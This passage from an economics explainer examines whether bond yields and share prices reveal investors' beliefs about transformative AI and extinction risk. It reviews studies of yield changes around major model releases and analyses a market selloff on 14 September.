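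The effect may depend on who owns the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argued that people would compete to buy a claim on AI's future earnings before it replaced their labour, which would push interest rates up. Blockworks reported that in the model from a later Maresca paper, the risk-free rate instead falls to near zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

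Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they don't know how AI will affect them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers high growth expectations from technology companies' spending, because such spending risks bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the paper's model predicts only a moderate rise in interest rates, because people also save heavily in case the boom doesn't arrive.

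Similarly, people who fear extinction still have to plan for survival, because their savings matter only if they survive. If AI might also take their jobs, saving more could make sense.

Finally, investors may misjudge the risk. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He expects that most people would want to hold off on using it, yet they react calmly to similar estimates for AI. He attributes this to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. If he is right, neither share prices nor bond prices would fully reflect the danger.

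### What bond yields did when labs released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and then from 30 days before to 30 days after. To check whether chance could explain the results, it compares them with results for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

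Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after a release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline. After allowing for the many maturities tested, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time with the 15-day window and 13% of the time with the 30-day window. Most economists would not consider the 30-day result convincing.

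Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The decline in yields was concentrated around the 17. They found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around either group, which is another reason to doubt that share prices are a good gauge of beliefs about AI.

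Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if better models had made investors more afraid of extinction or more confident of a growth boom. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies instead that each release lowered either investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Across 30 releases, the second explanation requires a total drop of almost three points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large.

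They also tested whether extinction beliefs could be the only cause. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices changed, at least for bonds maturing in nine years or more, so something else must have contributed, such as lower expected inflation.

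Other economists have proposed explanations that do not require pessimism about growth. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The bond manager PIMCO also expects that AI could lower rates in the medium term, through extra saving and better public finances (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*). However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring US government bonds against default, which is evidence against the safer-debt explanation.

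The type of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Because these results are opposite and each has several possible explanations, a move in yields after AI news cannot yet be used to measure extinction risk.

### What investors could have priced on 14 September

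Investors who sold on 14 September might have feared a catastrophe, new regulation or lower AI spending. The table compares how each fear should move prices, all else equal, with how they moved.

| | Chip suppliers | Hyperscalers | Companies with little AI business | Long-term interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater risk of extinction | Fall | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Legal limits on AI progress | Fall | Rise if savings exceed lost sales | Little change | Probably fall |
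| Companies choose to spend less on AI | Fall | Rise if savings exceed lost sales | Little change | Probably fall |
| Actual change | Chip index −5.86% | Most rose, Amazon fell | About −0.2% on average | 10-year yield +0.02 points |

A large, sudden increase in the perceived risk of extinction would have hurt the shares of both suppliers and their customers, so the split between the two groups is good evidence against one. Interest rates rose slightly, as the theory predicts when extinction risk increases, but they followed the oil price.

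The prices are a much weaker guide to how high investors thought the risk was to begin with. An investor who already put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and still did after the weekend, had no new reason to trade. Amodei's essay also combined a warning with a plan to reduce the danger. Some investors may have become both more worried about AI and more hopeful about controlling it, which would have moved prices very little.

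Regulation and lower spending are much harder to tell apart. A legal limit on training would hurt Nvidia mainly by reducing its customers' orders, so the table shows the same predicted pattern for both. Shares in Chinese AI labs might have helped to distinguish them, since limits that applied only to American companies should benefit their Chinese competitors. Shares in the American labs would have been more useful, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in September.

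Investors' stated worries appear to be more about money than about law or extinction. On 25 September, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) described the market's main concerns as overvaluation, dependence on a few companies and circular financing. These concerns fit the later selloffs better than the one on 14 September.
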